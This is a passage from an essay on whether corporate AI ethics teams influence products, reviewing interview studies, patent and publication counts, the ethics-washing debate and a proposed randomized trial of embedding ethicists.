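Meta's plan to automate most risk assessments and its rules letting chatbots flirt with children became public in 2025, after the company had closed both teams. Either team might have objected, though Meta's chief ethicist had approved the chatbot rules. Twitter's ethics team had published studies of the company's algorithms, including one in 2021 on which politicians' posts its timeline amplified. Under Musk, the company published part of its recommendation code in March 2023, a step towards openness, but it doesn't appear to have published similar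 studies of how the code affects people.

OpenAI could still delay or stop a model over safety concerns after the reported break-up of its Preparedness team. About a week after the break-up, it slowed its work on Astra over the risk of cyberattacks. By early October it had also cancelled a model because of safety problems found in testing, according to The News International. However, much of the work on Astra's dangers must have happened while the team was intact, and the attack on Hugging Face had just given everyone at OpenAI a strong reason to be careful. The new arrangement has not yet been tested during a year without such an incident, when a rival is ahead.

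The central team hadn't prevented that attack either, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that keeping Preparedness together would have been enough.

### One team's job or everyone's

Companies that disperse their ethicists usually argue that ethics works better when everyone does it. OpenAI's statement that AI ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" is the shortest version of this. There is a good deal to be said for it:

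- The people who build a product make hundreds of small decisions that never reach a central team.
- A central team of seven can't look closely at everything a company the size of Microsoft makes.
- Engineers may stop thinking about harm if they believe that somebody else does it for them. Bakalar made a similar point while she was still OpenAI's ethicist.

A company can also keep a central team in place but neglect it. When OpenAI founded its Superalignment team in 2023 to work on controlling future AI, it promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Fortune later reported that the team never received it. By that account, the team had been short of resources long before OpenAI closed it in May 2024.

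The opposing argument is that when everyone shares a duty, no one takes responsibility for it. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students overheard what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Strangers in a laboratory aren't much like colleagues with job descriptions, so we can't infer much about companies from the size of the effect. But the same thing could easily happen when five departments sign a long document.

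Whether dispersing an ethics unit makes a company safer depends on whether product teams stay diligent once the specialists have gone, which a company can't assume. Suppose a central team would catch a harmful chatbot rule 70% of the time, and the company replaces it with five product teams, each with an independent 30% chance of catching the rule. The chance that at least one team catches it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, which is better than the central team's. But if each team relies on the others and its own chance falls to 5%, the chance that at least one catches the rule is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

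An ethicist dispersed to a product team may also have no senior colleague in her own field to back her up when she disagrees with her manager. Some harms span several products. If people grow dependent on a chatbot that they use through several apps, each app's team may see only a small part of the problem.

A company can remedy most of these difficulties by dispersing the work but keeping a named person responsible for each part. A small central team can set the tests and compare results across products, while embedded staff handle daily decisions. Microsoft had a similar arrangement until it cut its Ethics and Society team.

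OpenAI has kept more of this structure for safety than for ethics. Its safety leads all report to Jain, but it has named nobody to take over Bakalar's ethics work.

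## What studies across companies show about influence

Much of what the public knows about ethics teams comes from people who quit or lost their jobs. Since about 2019, academic researchers have also interviewed companies' AI ethics staff, usually promising them anonymity. These interviews cover ordinary periods as well as scandals.

### Twenty-six people at eight companies

In *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer came closest to asking whether ethics staff change products. Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, or had done so in the previous three years. Ten were product or project managers and nine were engineers. Five of the companies mainly served businesses, and the other three ran social media platforms.

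The study left out researchers who only write papers. Most of DeepMind Ethics & Society's staff in 2017 would probably not have qualified, since they worked in parallel to the product teams. The people Ahlawat interviewed were therefore closer to products than the staff of many ethics units are, and one would expect them to have more influence.

Participants had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. A new measurement doesn't disrupt anyone's work, but a mitigation may force the product team to drop a feature or delay a launch. One participant's team had built a fairness metric into their company's system for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different users. "Getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another", the participant said.

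Participants could describe at length how they identified problems, but many knew little about what happened next. Ahlawat and colleagues cite 12 of the 26 as saying they had little insight into product teams' final decisions, or that ethics was only one of many things those teams weighed. Ahlawat adapted her questions to each person, so the other 14 didn't necessarily know more.

Three months before launch, one applied scientist joined a high-priority project to help reduce its harms. The scientist was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, so a lack of process can't explain these instructions.

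The same scientist described two less bleak cases. Before a generative AI product was released, the scientist's team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused to limit a feature it thought would sell, but accepted the stricter advice for other parts of the system. The advice led to some mitigation, but the product team chose where. The scientist also described auditing a product whose makers gave the ethics staff no proper access, so the staff had to write scripts to scrape data from their own company's system.

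Many participants didn't want the final say. Ahlawat and colleagues cite nine who saw their main contribution as supplying good analysis, including an applied scientist who thought it right that product managers made the decisions. This modesty has some merit, because product managers know more about costs and what users need. But ethicists who think of themselves as advisers are unlikely to ask for the authority to stop a product.

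### Arguments that moved product teams

Ethics staff who can't give orders have to persuade. Participants relied on three arguments:

- Regulation: the company could break a law, or a law that was on its way. This worked best. One participant said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, it would override "any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement".
- Product quality: a chatbot that invents facts or insults people is a bad chatbot, and fewer businesses will buy it. Some participants used this argument as a tactic, while others sincerely thought that ethics and quality were the same thing.
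- Crisis: the newspapers had found a problem, or an election was coming. Product teams then let ethics staff make changes they would normally have resisted. One engineer's emergency work on sensitive content led to a broader project on such content in general.

The study's title plays on "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company can release. Ahlawat and colleagues use "minimum viable ethics" to mean the narrow set of concerns that these arguments cover. Describing what falls outside that set, a manager who worked on fairness said that if there was no legal risk in the near future and fairness would seriously hurt the product's results, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

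Work to address harms to small groups is hard to justify because the quality argument depends on how many users benefit. An engineer who wanted to promote local civic content met resistance from a product team that saw it as a "little sliver of content". Explainability and users' control over their experience also suffered when teams moved to compliance work. One participant said their team was now doing the right thing for the company and "not for the people who are actually going to be using these products".

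A company can also accept an argument and make the wrong change in response. For example, a company worried about offensive output may block every sentence that mentions a certain identity. That lowers its own risk, but leaves people with that identity with a product that can't talk about them.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry staff and found that people often won support with similar arguments, pointing to regulation, long-term profit and reputation. Customer demand also helped, for example when buyers asked for AI systems that could explain their outputs. Regulation often had an effect before it came into force, because companies hired people and wrote policies in anticipation.

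If the threat of regulation is an ethicist's best argument, a company that lobbies successfully against regulation also weakens its own ethicists.

### What has changed since 2019

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed "ethics owners", the people responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies. Some had instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities", which is a much smaller job than looking for harm. The researchers argued that companies fitted ethics into existing habits, such as trusting talented engineers, looking for technical fixes and leaving hard choices to the market.

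Bogdana Rakova and three co-authors (2021) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations and asked them to compare current practice with what they hoped for. According to a summary by Ahlawat and colleagues, the main obstacles were that nobody was accountable for decisions and that companies chose projects haphazardly, often in reaction to events. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the co-authors, later ran Twitter's machine-learning ethics team until Elon Musk closed it.

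Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, described ethics staff as "ethics entrepreneurs", who have to win support for new practices because they can't impose them. Product goals and metrics took priority over ethics, and staff took a personal risk when they raised problems. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their own company. The sample is tiny and made up of acquaintances, but ethics staff are unlikely to persuade managers who don't know about them.

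Also in 2023, Wesley Deng, who later led the review of 161 studies, published a study based on interviews and workshops with 23 people at 17 companies. Participants often "piggybacked" on procedures that product teams already had to follow, for example by adding fairness questions to a privacy review. This gets ethics into the process with little extra effort, but participants worried that it compromised the work.

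Only Ahlawat and colleagues separated whether a company had adopted ethics procedures from whether its products changed. The distinction matters because the procedures have clearly improved. Before 2022, according to Deng and colleagues, staff typically tested for bias only if someone happened to care or the press had found a problem. More recent studies describe specialised jobs, regular tests and mandatory checklists. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards employees' performance targets. In one of the better-designed studies, a researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought their field had come to take ethics more seriously.

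Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often don't make this work a priority. They describe small teams, short deadlines and burnout, and some of the complaints date from 2024 and 2025. Many of the studies recruit similar people from a small field, so their findings aren't fully independent. Still, five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

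Product managers' views differ from those of ethicists, but researchers have studied them much less. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), based on interviews and a survey, found that many product managers working with generative AI don't see themselves as deciding what is ethical and instead follow the company's existing rules. They can take small steps on their own, but larger ones depend on incentives and support from leadership.

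The ethicists' accounts make this finding worrying, because if the ethicist thinks the product manager decides and the product manager thinks the rules decide, nobody may consider a harm that the rules don't mention. The finding also suggests that ethicists would do better to get a rule changed than to persuade managers one at a time.

The biggest gap in this research concerns the companies that build the most capable models. Most studies in the review cover older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that score loan applicants. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where they think the pace and stakes may produce different problems. There appears to be no comparable interview study of these companies, so what is known about them comes mostly from journalists, former staff and the companies themselves.

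### Counting papers and patents

Researchers can avoid relying on staff's own accounts by counting what companies publish and patent. Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, did this on a very large scale:

1. They collected about 680,000 papers that firms with at least one AI patent had published between 2010 and 2022, and 5.3 million from 100 leading American universities.
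2. They picked out the papers on responsible AI, meaning research on its ethical, social and legal effects. They did this once with a trained classifier and once with a search for keywords that experts had suggested.
3. They used a database of 32.7 million citations from American patents to scientific papers to see how often inventors drew on this research.

Nearly 90% of the firms with AI patents had published no responsible AI research. Among firms that had published any AI research, only 11.2% did what Ahmed and colleagues considered substantive work on responsible AI. Companies also covered a narrower range of topics than universities, with less on moral questions and the environment. Company patents rarely cited responsible AI research.

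The figure for patent holders includes firms that publish no AI research, and it seems harsh to criticize those firms for not publishing on ethics. The 11.2% figure is a fairer test of whether companies that do AI research neglect ethics, though it depends on what counts as substantive.

The patent figures are less useful as a measure of influence. Companies patent inventions to stop others from copying them, but ethics research often leads to decisions that produce no patent, such as refusing a contract, setting an age limit or removing a feature. Twitter's researchers, for example, recommended removing the photo-cropping tool. An inventor can also use a paper without citing it, or cite one only because a patent examiner might ask about it.

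Timing is another problem. The responsible AI conferences in the sample date from 2018 and the data end in 2022, so inventors had at most four years to cite any paper from them. The data also end just as ChatGPT was released, before companies began to publish long safety reports with each model. Most of those reports aren't peer reviewed, so a new count by the same method would miss them too.

Researchers also disagree widely about what to count. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) also traced papers to patents, but started from 1,747 papers, whereas Ahmed and colleagues' keyword search had found about 36,000. Fairness and privacy made up more than 60% of the smaller set. The study excluded any paper with fewer citations than years since publication. This filter removes poor work, but it also removes ignored papers, which matter as much as successful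 ones in a study of influence.

### Testing the ethics-washing charge

Critics who accuse a company of ethics washing need to show three things:

- The company does ethics work to protect its reputation or discourage regulation.
- The company gets that benefit.
- Its conduct stays as it would have been anyway.

The evidence on why companies adopt responsible AI practices is mixed. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, collected the responsible AI principles of over 8,700 firms and linked them to job advertisements, publications and patents. They argue that firms commit to principles partly because AI scientists want them to and are hard to hire. This motive is self-interested, but it isn't quite the one critics allege, and it gives scientists some power to hold companies to their principles. However, studies in the 2026 review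 describe companies that adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations.

Critics have a better argument about the benefit, drawn from older fields of law. American law against discrimination at work was vague about what employers had to do, so companies designed their own offices and procedures. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that judges gradually came to treat having these procedures as evidence that a company was obeying the law. The legal scholar Ari Waldman has described the same development in privacy law, and Ahlawat and colleagues expect it to happen with AI if regulators write vague rules.

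It's unclear whether AI ethics work has already brought companies lighter regulation. The European Union passed its AI Act, and California passed SB 53, after companies had spent years publishing principles and hiring ethicists. Nobody has shown that these laws would have been stricter without that work, though critics can argue that they would have been.

Ethics work inside companies sometimes changes what they do. Anthropic let Claude end abusive conversations because of its own research, and Ahlawat's participants described many smaller changes. The interviews largely support the criticism that these changes cost the companies little, but inexpensive changes are still changes in conduct and can protect people. The interviews also support a narrower criticism that ethics staff seldom win when the company would lose money and faces no legal risk or scandal.

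In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepts that companies use the language of ethics to avoid regulation, but argues that critics often go too far. Some conclude that ethics itself is a public relations exercise, or that people must choose between moral philosophy and political action. Bietti calls this "ethics bashing". She sees moral philosophy as a way of examining any arrangement, including a company's right to regulate itself. Someone who says the law should restrict face recognition is already making a moral argument.

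Bietti is right about philosophy as a discipline, but her argument does little to support corporate ethics units. A philosopher employed by a company, unlike one at a university, needs the company's permission to question whether a product should exist. Most of the staff in these studies had narrower jobs than that.

Across the industry, "decoupling", a term both Ali and Ahlawat use, describes the evidence better than "ethics washing", though the latter charge may well fit particular companies. Most of the ethics staff seem sincere and many of the procedures are real, but people outside the ethics units make the decisions that cost money.

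### Whether to leave

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published a post called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Ethicists at these companies face a similar choice about whether to stay.

The interview studies partly support him. If ethics staff mostly win changes the company already has reason to make, the public loses little when they resign. Ethics staff may also help the company move faster. Three of Ahlawat's participants argued that neglecting ethics held back AI innovation, because a company couldn't safely release its models without ethics work. This is a good argument to make to an executive, but it should worry employees who think companies are releasing models too fast.

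The first argument for ethics staff to stay at a company is that they have access to unreleased models and early plans. Crises also briefly give them unusual power, which only people who are already there can use. Ahlawat and colleagues borrow the term "soft resistance" for what such staff do. These methods look timid to people outside the company, but some of the staff's colleagues think they are radical.

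An employee deciding whether to leave should compare herself with whoever would replace her. Suppose she gets five serious problems fixed in a year and her successor would get three fixed. If she left, two fewer problems would get fixed each year, or five fewer if the company left her post empty, as OpenAI did with its ethics lead. She should weigh that loss against what she could do elsewhere. At a regulator, she might help write a rule that binds every company, and legal requirements influenced product teams most.

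If Ahmed and Jia are right that companies adopt principles to attract scientists, a large group that threatens to resign together has bargaining power. If the group does leave, though, the people who remain are likely to be those who cared least.

Leaving makes most sense for someone who has lost access to models and plans, or whose advice nobody has to respond to. Someone who can name decisions they changed has a good reason to stay, especially if the company gave something up to make those changes. The evidence can't settle whether staff at frontier laboratories should stay or leave, because hardly anyone has studied them.

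### What the evidence can't show

The interview studies rely almost entirely on accounts from people who volunteered to talk. Ahlawat found participants through LinkedIn, personal contacts, online ethics groups and suggestions from other participants. These accounts could understate influence if frustrated staff are keener to take part, or overstate it if staff exaggerate what they achieved, and nobody knows which bias is stronger.

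Secrecy makes it hard to check how much influence ethics units have. Many participants didn't want the researchers to name their companies or teams, so readers can't compare their accounts with the products. Participants also often lacked information. One manager said product teams sometimes hid release dates even from the people who were supposed to assess the products for harm.

The studies probably miss bad ideas that a product manager dropped early after talking with an ethicist, and so do counts of refusals. A year later, neither the manager nor the ethicist may remember the conversation. Even when a team makes a change on an ethicist's advice, it is hard to tell how much harm the change prevented.

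The most basic difficulty in measuring influence is that nobody can observe the same company without its ethics unit. Comparing companies with and without units is a poor substitute, because those with units tend to be richer and get more press attention. Of the 161 studies in the 2026 review, 106 used interviews and only two were controlled experiments.

### A study that could do better

Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often a company approves an update that failed a bias test. The company may already have the records to do this. If 40 versions of a chatbot failed a flattery test in a year and managers approved 38 of them unchanged, the test would have had very little influence.

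A company could assign ethicists to product teams at random to find out what the ethicists themselves contribute. Few companies have enough ethicists for every team, so a random draw is also a fair way to assign them. If 100 teams were preparing launches, 50 would get an ethicist from the planning stage and the other 50 would go through the normal checks. Each team would file its plans before the draw. After launch, outside testers who didn't know which teams had an ethicist would look for serious flaws.

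Suppose that they found serious flaws in 20 of the 50 products made without an ethicist and in 10 of the 50 made with one. The flaw rates would be 40% and 20%, a difference of 20 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 50) ≈ 0.09

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 38 points. A trial of this size could just about detect that ethicists halve the number of flawed products. It would probably miss a smaller benefit, so several companies would have to pool their results.

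The trial should also record how many launches were late, and by how much, because delays hurt the company and sometimes the public. It would need a rule for emergencies, since it would be wrong to withhold an ethicist from a team that had found a serious danger. Teams would also talk to one another. If an ethicist's advice spread to teams without one, the two groups would become more alike, and the trial would understate the ethicist's influence.

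A lottery can't measure influence on one-time decisions, such as whether to sign a contract with the Pentagon. For those, the ethicists could write down their advice beforehand and give a dated copy to someone outside the company, who would publish it after two years. Readers could then compare the advice with what the company did. They still wouldn't know what the company would have done without the advice, but they would know what the ethicists had recommended and when, which isn't known for most of these companies' past decisions.
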